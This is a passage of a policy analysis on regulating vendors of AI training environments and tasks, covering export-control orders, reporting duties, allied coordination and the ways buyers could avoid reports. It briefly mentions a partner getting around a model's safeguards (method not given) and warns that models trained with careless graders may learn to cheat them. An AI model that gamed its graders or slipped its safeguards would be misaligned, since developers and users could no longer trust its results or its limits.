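The Commerce Department can act quickly under export law. On Friday 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

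According to Rozenshtein, the administration said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. Fable 5 became fairly broadly available again, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved cybersecurity uses (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026, *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability*).

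Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells a company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. BIS can send one without consulting the public first. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, yet applied to foreigners from every country. The EAR treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive answers and never see the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic released the technology to them. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made this argument.

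A letter to a data vendor would have a firmer legal basis, because sending an environment file abroad is plainly an export. Suppose the Singapore company is to receive 100 tasks on the first day of each month from March to May, and BIS writes to the vendor on 15 March. The vendor knows its three customers, so it could comply that afternoon. The letter would stop the last 200 tasks, but the vendor could not recall the first 100. Anthropic, by contrast, could cut off people who were already using its models.

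A letter that copied the June order's focus on nationality would be much harder to obey. A large vendor may have tens of thousands of contractors, and many of the people vendors contract with are foreigners. If an environment's source code or a task's solution counted as restricted technology, the vendor would need to know the nationality or residence status of everyone who worked on it, and might have to stop the project for all of them until it found out. Steptoe warns that an employer that excludes people from jobs solely because of their citizenship may break anti-discrimination law. An order about training data should therefore name customers, or define them by ownership and headquarters, and say how it applies to the vendor's own staff.

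BIS can send letters quickly, but it still needs reports, because it can write to a vendor only about a sale it has heard of. Until now it has mostly had to rely on leaks and the press. With a short report before delivery, BIS would know when a letter was worth sending.

### Domestic sales, and what only Congress can supply

Export law and IEEPA would still not cover the undeclared Californian project, because an American vendor would be selling to an American buyer in the United States. The most promising existing power comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department uses it to survey industries, and President Biden relied on it in October 2023 when he ordered American developers of powerful AI models to report on their training and security. That order is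 no longer in force, but its end did not change the act.

BIS could require every large American vendor to answer a questionnaire about its sales in the previous year, including sales to American customers. The act does not require a foreign interest or an export, and it restricts the release of confidential answers. A single survey would replace much of the guesswork about prices, order sizes and the number of customers, so the government could set its reporting threshold using better evidence than 18 interviews and some leaked accounts.

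The survey power has serious limits as the basis for a permanent duty. The government can use a questionnaire to ask what a vendor knows, but the act gives it no clear authority to make the vendor verify a customer's owner or obtain an end-use statement. A court might also doubt that every order for accounting tasks concerns national defence. The maximum penalty for refusing to answer is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and the fine alone would not deter a company of Mercor's size. The survey power also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

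A new statute could cover what the existing laws leave out. It could apply to both American and foreign customers, and include ready-made datasets, hosted environments and the supply of experts. It could require customer checks as well as reports, protect the reports from release, and override contract terms that oblige vendors to warn their customers. The First Amendment would still apply, so vendors should have to report facts rather than predictions.

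According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and consider export restrictions and IEEPA sanctions against them. The bill would not affect data vendors' customers, because they pay for what they receive.

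One of four bills in a bipartisan Senate package from August 2026 would make BIS review whether American affiliates of companies on the Entity List can obtain products that their foreign parents cannot (Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*). This gap affects data vendors. If a listed Chinese company had a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, an environment delivered to its office in California would not leave the country, and the buyer would not be a foreign person under the EAR. Another bill would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service, some of whom could help if the agency had to review graders.

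None of these bills would impose a duty on data vendors. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a huge margin, but the Senate has moved slowly on it, which suggests that a vendor statute would take years unless a scandal sped it up. A government that wanted to act sooner could start with a survey under the Defense Production Act and an export rule for Chinese buyers, and ask Congress for the remaining authority.

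### Where American law reaches across borders

The government's reach depends on where the buyer and seller are. The table assumes that the product is an environment with tasks and that no new statute has been passed.

| Sale | What American law could reach | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| US vendor to foreign buyer | Environment files under the EAR; most sales under IEEPA, with a new order | Under the EAR, text-only tasks on ordinary subjects and most services; under IEEPA, possibly ready-made written tasks |
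| US vendor's foreign operation to foreign buyer | American-made software under the EAR; sales by a branch under IEEPA | Most tasks that a separate foreign subsidiary makes and sells abroad |
| Foreign vendor to US buyer | The buyer, through a survey; the purchase itself, if a foreign adversary controls the vendor | The vendor's own records, unless it has a presence in the United States |
| Foreign vendor to foreign buyer | Products containing enough controlled American software or technology | Nearly everything else |

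An American vendor's branch in Singapore is legally part of the American company, so rules under IEEPA normally bind it. They usually don't bind a separately incorporated Singapore subsidiary, because it is a foreign company. Hovde writes that several American companies run labelling operations in China to serve Chinese customers. Sapien, which began in Canada and has its headquarters in San Francisco, employs labellers in China. A Chinese subsidiary could hire Chinese accountants to write tasks for Alibaba without any American product crossing a border.

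The EAR would cover the subsidiary's product because of the American code it contains only if controlled American content exceeded a set share of the product's value, usually 25 percent. Ordinary EAR99 code does not normally count towards that share. BIS could remove the minimum, as it did for chips in November, but it would then be claiming authority over a Chinese-made task even if the only American content were a reused login screen.

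Regulating the parent would be more sensible. Congress made American companies liable for their foreign subsidiaries' dealings with Iran, and it could require vendors to report their subsidiaries' sales. The bulk-data rule also bars Americans from knowingly directing foreign companies to make prohibited deals, which would cover a manager in San Francisco who arranged such a deal. A Chinese subsidiary might still have trouble sending its customer records to its American parent. According to the Department of Justice, China reviews transfers abroad of "important data", a category it defines vaguely.

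The US government could not easily inspect the files of an Indian vendor that sells to American developers, but it could ask the developers what they bought. A statute might require any developer that buys from a vendor outside the reporting scheme to file the report itself. Honest developers would file reliable reports, but the kind of developer the government is looking for would file a false report or none.

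Commerce has a separate power to block purchases of technology and services from companies under a foreign adversary's control. Hovde would use it against vendors that might corrupt American models with bad data or steal secrets. She otherwise wants American developers to buy freely from abroad, partly because Indian vendors that depend on American customers may be more willing to improve their security and keep sensitive data from China.

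When a foreign vendor sells to a foreign buyer, as UniPat does to Alibaba, the sale is for practical purposes beyond the reach of American law. American AI companies may provide an indirect way to reach these vendors. According to Dagher, vendors now use leading AI models to generate data and judge attempts, and Mercor spends more on this than on its employees. If a foreign vendor depends on American models for the same work, the company supplying them could require it to answer questions as a condition of service. The vendor could switch to Chinese models, but its tasks might be worse.

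### Other countries' laws

The European Union's AI Act places no comparable duty on data vendors. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, much as California does. The closest provision for suppliers concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company that supplies tools, services or components for such a system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical help needed to comply with the act. A know-your-customer duty would instead require the supplier to collect information about the developer.

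Europe also controls exports of software and technology with military uses, but its controls mostly cover the same specialised items as the American list. European data protection law restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. That law would not stop a vendor from selling an imitation spreadsheet, but a vendor in Europe would need a lawful way to send an American agency the name of a customer's owner.

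The closest existing duty is in Article 33 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, which requires intermediaries in data transactions to ask where the data came from, verify the identities of both parties and keep records. It covers brokers and marketplaces, so it apparently would not apply to a vendor selling its own tasks. It also does not require anyone to ask how the buyer will use the data.

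China is also considering limits on training-data exports. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad, according to Dagher. If China imposes such limits, American politicians who want similar ones will find it easier to argue that training data is a strategic asset. Companies that operate in both countries may then have to satisfy both governments before moving a dataset between their own offices.

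### What allies would have to agree

An American duty would work better if the other countries with capable vendors adopted it too. Suppose a developer buys $400,000 of tasks from each of three vendors, one each in the United States, Britain and India, and each country requires a report above $500,000. No government would receive a report, even though the developer had spent $1.2 million in total. The three countries would need a lower filing threshold, the same definition of a task, and a way to match buyers across their records. They could exchange scrambled registration numbers, as vendors might within one country, and share a customer's details only when its combined purchases passed an agreed limit.

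Banking has a precedent for this kind of cooperation. Seven large economies set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. Its members inspect one another, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. A smaller group could do the same for data vendors, since most of the important vendors are in a few countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, would be a poor place to start, because it acts by consensus and Russia, as a member, could block proposals.

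Allies would also want to know what Washington would do with the information. A French developer such as Mistral might reasonably object if its American vendors reported its training plans to the US government, particularly if France could not see American developers' orders. The June order made such objections more likely, since it came without warning and angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. In November, BIS also imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Singapore, where the invented customer has its office, might want something in return for checking such companies on America's behalf.

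The easiest arrangement to negotiate would probably leave each government in charge of its own vendors' reports. Members would exchange matches on undeclared projects and listed dangerous subjects, where their interests are closest. Each would set its own policy on sales to China. Washington could not count on its allies to stop Tencent from buying legal questions in London, but it would have a better chance of learning that somebody was secretly building an agent with tasks bought in three countries.

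## How buyers could avoid the duty, and what would stay visible

A developer could stay out of the reports by making its own tasks, having an AI model write them, downloading free ones, buying from a foreign vendor, or buying through somebody else. How much it would lose by doing so depends partly on the covered vendors' share of the supply.

### How concentrated the trade is

Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. He wants to restrict sales to China, and a concentrated market helps his case. ChinaTalk's reporters looked for vendors one by one and describe dozens, with new ones appearing all the time. Both accounts could be true if the large labelling firms take most of the money and the start-ups share the rest. The count presumably covers only the tasks developers buy, not those they make themselves.

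Dagher thinks developers stay with the big vendors because those vendors' years of know-how would cost too much to replace. The collapse of Scale AI's business with Meta's rivals suggests developers can switch when they have to, although much of that work went to other American vendors such as Surge. A rich developer can also create new suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often their first customer, and advises some of them on building environments. Anthropic probably wants competition to bring prices down, but it has to manage many vendors as a result.

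A regulator could therefore see most of the trade, by value, by supervising four companies. It would see less of the unknown developers it was looking for, because they might well prefer to buy from a start-up that badly needs its first customer.

### Making environments in-house

One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" lately. Environment start-ups lose business when developers bring this work in-house, so a founder has little reason to exaggerate the trend. Still, this was one person among 18, and nobody has published a figure for how much in-housing occurs.

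Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI is building its own data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and has a private platform, Feather, for its contractors' work. They also say that xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched, and that Google doesn't need to pay anyone to copy Sheets, Docs and Slides because it owns them. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research to the industry and states much of this as its own belief, but anyone can read xAI's job advertisements.

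A developer that makes its own tasks saves the vendor's margin, which was about a third of the price at Mercor, but it takes over the hardest part of the vendor's job. Another founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but that "managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher worried that contractors might secretly have a chatbot write their tasks. For one recent test suite, according to Dagher, Mercor had 256 professionals each spend five to ten days building simulated companies, a total of 1,280 to 2,560 working days. A developer with 20 employees would struggle to supervise that much work.

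AI research tasks are an exception because the developer's own staff are the experts, which Barber and Denain list as a reason for working in-house. A company training a model to improve AI systems could write those tasks without hiring anyone, and an official reading vendors' reports might see only its orders for spreadsheet and email tasks.

A reporting duty would probably push only a little more data work in-house, because developers already have reasons to prefer doing it there. The developers best able to do so are large and well known, so the agency would mostly lose statistics about companies it was already watching.

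### Buying abroad

The American share of the market is high partly because foreign vendors have been weaker. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has helped build open AI models, visited Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers in April 2026. In an interview in Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), he said one of America's main advantages was its mature industry for training data that takes high skill to produce. His tour was short, but he saw more than most outsiders do.

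China is trying to catch up. Kourabi and Patel report that Chinese venture capitalists are setting up vendors to serve local developers at lower prices. They expect that success would "drastically accelerate" Chinese developers' use of reinforcement learning, if the developers have enough computing power. Local governments are helping too. *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data* (Feng and Cao, 2025) describes a visit to an office in Shenyang, one of seven Chinese cities that want to become data hubs. The city offers cheap loans and office space. Workers at the office were labelling street maps for a self-driving system, which is much simpler than writing a grader for an accountant's work. A buyer outside China has better choices, such as Toloka, which is registered in Amsterdam and specialises in datasets for technical fields of science and engineering.

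The spyware trade shows how sellers may respond to controls. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has mapped that market from 1992 to 2024. Its *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to get round one country's export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after controls restricted its sales there. A data vendor could move even more easily because it delivers its product as files.

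A data vendor would gain much less by moving abroad than a spyware vendor would, because export controls can stop a spyware vendor from selling, whereas a reporting duty would leave the data sale lawful. The data vendor would also still want American customers, and a statute could make those customers report what they bought from it.

Buyers, like sellers, can move. *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, by Jacobs, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese developers steadily shifted training to foreign-owned data centres after Washington tightened controls on an Nvidia chip in April 2025. They gave up little because those data centres had advanced Nvidia chips. But a developer that left American data vendors today would probably get worse tasks.

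A developer might buy environments before a reporting duty began, much as DeepSeek stocked up on chips before the latest controls and could keep training at home. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI reuses its copied websites for later models, so the software would last, though a better model would need harder tasks. The government could limit this by having vendors list the previous year's sales in their first report.

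Chinese buyers would have the most reason to use vendors outside the country imposing the duty, particularly if they expected reports to lead to a ban. Chinese investors were already backing Chinese vendors in January 2026 without any such duty, so the duty would add to an existing shift.

### Having a model write the tasks

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the University of North Carolina and the software company Snowflake, is the most thorough public test of AI-made environments. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 settings, such as an online shop. For each setting, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, designed a database, filled it with sample records, and programmed the tools an agent would use to read and change them. It also wrote code to compare the database before and after an attempt. When a program failed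 to run, the system sent the error message back to GPT-5 for another try, up to five times.

This cost about $570 for all 1,000 environments, not counting the researchers' time. Hiring people to write the same 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million at $200 each, the low end of the market.

Wang and colleagues then trained small open models on about half of the environments. One model's score on a test of software tool use rose from 53.8 to 65.9. The gain was 26.7 points on the simplest problems but only 1.1 on the hardest. The group was testing its own method, though it has released its code for others to check.

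Two AI judges examined a sample of 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74 of them and the other in 83. The bugs blocked between 11.5 and 14 percent of the tasks. Mechanize estimates that developers spend $2,400 on computing for each task they buy. At that rate, a developer using all 10,000 tasks would waste about $3.4 million if 14 percent were blocked. It could discard every task that no attempt solved, but it would also lose the hardest tasks that do work. Half of the tasks took an agent six steps or fewer, and none involved clicking through screens, so they are very different from a day's work in an accounts department.

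Researchers have also automated the creation of other kinds of training tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system in which a strong model creates machine-learning research tasks, tests them and discards the bad ones, with no human labelling. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system for programming tasks in which one AI agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third describes the problem. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four ways of generating command-line environments, each of which produced 100 that passed automatic checks. The most expensive used 2.88 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, and would cost $72 even at $25 per million tokens.

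Hausenloy and colleagues warned that developers might eventually generate their own data, though they thought synthetic data was not yet a viable alternative to human data. That assessment now looks out of date for short tasks with software tools. ChinaTalk suggests that once models have advanced enough, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra make a slide-making environment as buy an old one.

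Vendors use AI models heavily, so the tasks they sell may not involve much more human work. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" has a model throw together a buggy copy of a website. A good vendor's advantage is increasingly its ability to find the faults.

A duty on vendors would hardly affect how fast developers move from buying tasks to generating them. Generating a simple task already saves nearly its whole price, and most developers care far more about that saving than about avoiding a reporting requirement.

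### Free environments and stolen ones

Programming tasks are the easiest to get without buying them. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software on GitHub. An automated system kept changes that came with tests, rebuilt the software as it was before each change, and checked that the change made failing tests pass. This left 21,336 tasks, or just under 5 percent. A developer could repeat the process for the cost of computing and a few engineers' time.

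Free tasks are available to every competitor, vary in quality, and are far fewer for law, medicine or office work than for programming. Even so, a company that wanted only a programming agent could train it largely on public code and never contact a vendor. A duty on vendors would do little to encourage this, because free tasks are already the cheapest option.

Buyers of stolen tasks would also be missing from the vendor's reports. After the breach at Mercor in 2026, according to Kannegieter, someone allegedly offered the data for $1 million to any number of buyers. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, which is more than $1.5 million. It is unclear how much of the stolen data was usable for training, and a thief would not supply harder tasks as the buyer's model improved. The law could at least require vendors to report thefts, so that an agency would know which tasks had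 been stolen.

### Buying through somebody else

If a buyer uses an intermediary or a subsidiary, the vendor still files a report, but it names the wrong customer. An official would see, for example, that a consultancy with six employees had bought 300 day-long tasks, and could ask why it needed them.

The intermediary takes a commission and makes the product worse. Dagher describes how developers run experiments, find what the model still can't do, and return to the vendor for tasks that fill the gap. A developer buying through an intermediary has to pass these results through it or go without the tailored tasks. If it passes them on, the vendor learns that a customer claiming to have no capable model is buying for someone who has one.

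Concealment is the main advantage of this route, so a reporting duty would give developers more reason to use it. Drawing on lessons from spyware, the Atlantic Council advises that AI controls cover the whole chain of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and track people as well as companies, because spyware founders and staff often reappear at new firms. For data vendors, this would mean recording the names of each customer's directors and comparing them with those of earlier customers.

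### Adding up a $10 million project

Few developers would rely on a single way of avoiding the duty. Suppose a developer needs $10 million worth of environments and tasks for a project. It makes 40 percent in-house, generates 20 percent with a model and buys 10 percent abroad. It still buys the remaining 30 percent, worth $3 million, from covered vendors. That is six times a reporting threshold of $500,000.

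To stay out of the agency's view, the project would have to cut its covered purchases below $500,000, or 5 percent of the total. It would need another source for more than $2.5 million of the $3 million in tasks it still buys. The table shows how this changes with the size of the project, assuming that the agency can add up purchases the developer has split between vendors.

| Total value of the project's tasks | Bought from covered vendors at 30 percent | Share of covered purchases below which it disappears |
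|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000, not reported | 50 percent |
| $2 million | $600,000, reported | 25 percent |
| $10 million | $3 million, reported | 5 percent |
| $50 million | $15 million, reported | 1 percent |

A small project can go unreported without trying to avoid the duty, while a large one would have to stop using covered vendors almost entirely. If the threshold were lowered to $100,000, the $10 million project would also have to cut covered vendors to 1 percent of its spending.

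The reports would be a poor guide to the project's size, though. An official who saw $3 million of purchases could be looking at a $3 million project that buys everything, the $10 million project above, or a $60 million project that buys 5 percent.

### Does avoidance defeat the duty?

A sceptic would say that developers with something to hide will avoid the reports while honest companies file them, leaving the agency with an accurate register of the projects that worry it least. The evidence on AI-made tasks supports this objection, which will grow stronger as models get better at checking their own work. It is strongest for programming and AI research, where developers can already do without vendors most easily.

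The objection is weaker, however, for the many companies that keep projects quiet only to avoid alerting competitors, not to hide them from the government. If the form is confidential and leads to at most a few questions, such a company has little reason to avoid it by accepting poorer tasks. It would have a stronger reason if registration led to licensing requirements or inspections.

Others think avoidance is useful because it pushes buyers towards slower or worse supply. Dagher argues similarly that a policy that raises Beijing's costs is better than no policy, and that nobody treats chip smuggling as a reason to export the best chips freely. However, he is defending a ban on sales, whereas a reporting duty raises costs only for buyers who choose to avoid it.

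To estimate those costs, suppose the $10 million project hires its own experts to produce 2,500 tasks that it would otherwise buy for $1,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. If each task takes 12 hours to write and check, and an expert costs $100 an hour, the tasks cost $3 million, which is $500,000 more than buying them. The work takes 30,000 hours, or 30 people working full time for 25 weeks. If the project buys abroad instead and one task in five is again faulty, it wastes about $1.7 million.

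Running all 10,000 of the project's tasks would cost about $24 million in computing at Mechanize's rate, bringing the project's total cost to about $34 million. Avoiding the reports would add 1.5 to 5 percent to that total, which would not stop a determined developer. The delay could matter more, because tasks can become too easy for models within months.

A duty that drove a secret project to poor suppliers could make its agent less trustworthy as well as delay it, because a model trained with careless graders may learn to cheat them. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, a former Google researcher, as saying that broken environments "will make our models worse". Also, if Chinese buyers switched to domestic vendors, those vendors would improve with the extra business and would still be there if the United States later dropped the duty.

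The case for raising costs is therefore stronger over a short period than a long one, and for expert work such as law and medicine than for programming. It would be hard to justify a reporting duty on this ground alone, and a better reason is that most large projects would probably still buy something that vendors had to report.

### Records outside the vendor

Training tasks need computing power whoever made them, so a cloud provider's records could show a large training run even if the developer had bought nothing from a data vendor. But the $24 million of computing in the example is well below Egan and Heim's suggested threshold. To detect a run of that size, the government would need a lower threshold or the power to ask a provider about a particular customer. The government would still miss a developer that owned its chips or rented them abroad.

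When a developer asks a hosted model to write thousands of databases and graders, the model's provider has a record of the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic already search their records for customers who copy their models. Reading customers' requests to enforce the duty would raise serious privacy objections, and it would reveal nothing about a developer that ran an open model on its own machines. When Wang and colleagues generated environments with an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, their system still worked, but a judge found bugs in all 100 environments. A better model would presumably leave fewer bugs, and Lambert considered Moonshot's and Zhipu's the strongest open models in the world.

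Job advertisements are public, so an agency could start reading them without any new law. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* used them to study how Chinese developers get computing power, and found that Moonshot was hiring someone to buy cloud computing and MiniMax was hiring for its own data centres. Barber and Denain point to advertisements from xAI and Anthropic as evidence of in-house environment teams. An agency would have reason to question a company that claimed to make a simple assistant but advertised for 30 accountants to write graded tasks. Advertisements show what a company wants to do but not how much it has done, and a secretive company could recruit privately.

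Developers' own declarations would do the most to fill the gap, provided they listed separately the tasks a developer bought, made, generated and downloaded. An official could then compare the number of tasks the developer made with the size of its data team, and the total number with its computing bill. A dishonest developer could still lie, but its false figures would have to match records kept by other companies.

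In-house work also gives more people direct knowledge of the project, since 30 accountants on the developer's own payroll know whom they work for and roughly what the model is learning to do, while a contractor at a vendor may not know who the client is. The whistleblower rewards that Dagher describes apply to violations of emergency-powers rules, so they normally wouldn't cover a purely domestic project. Congress could offer similar rewards to employees who report a project their company should have declared.
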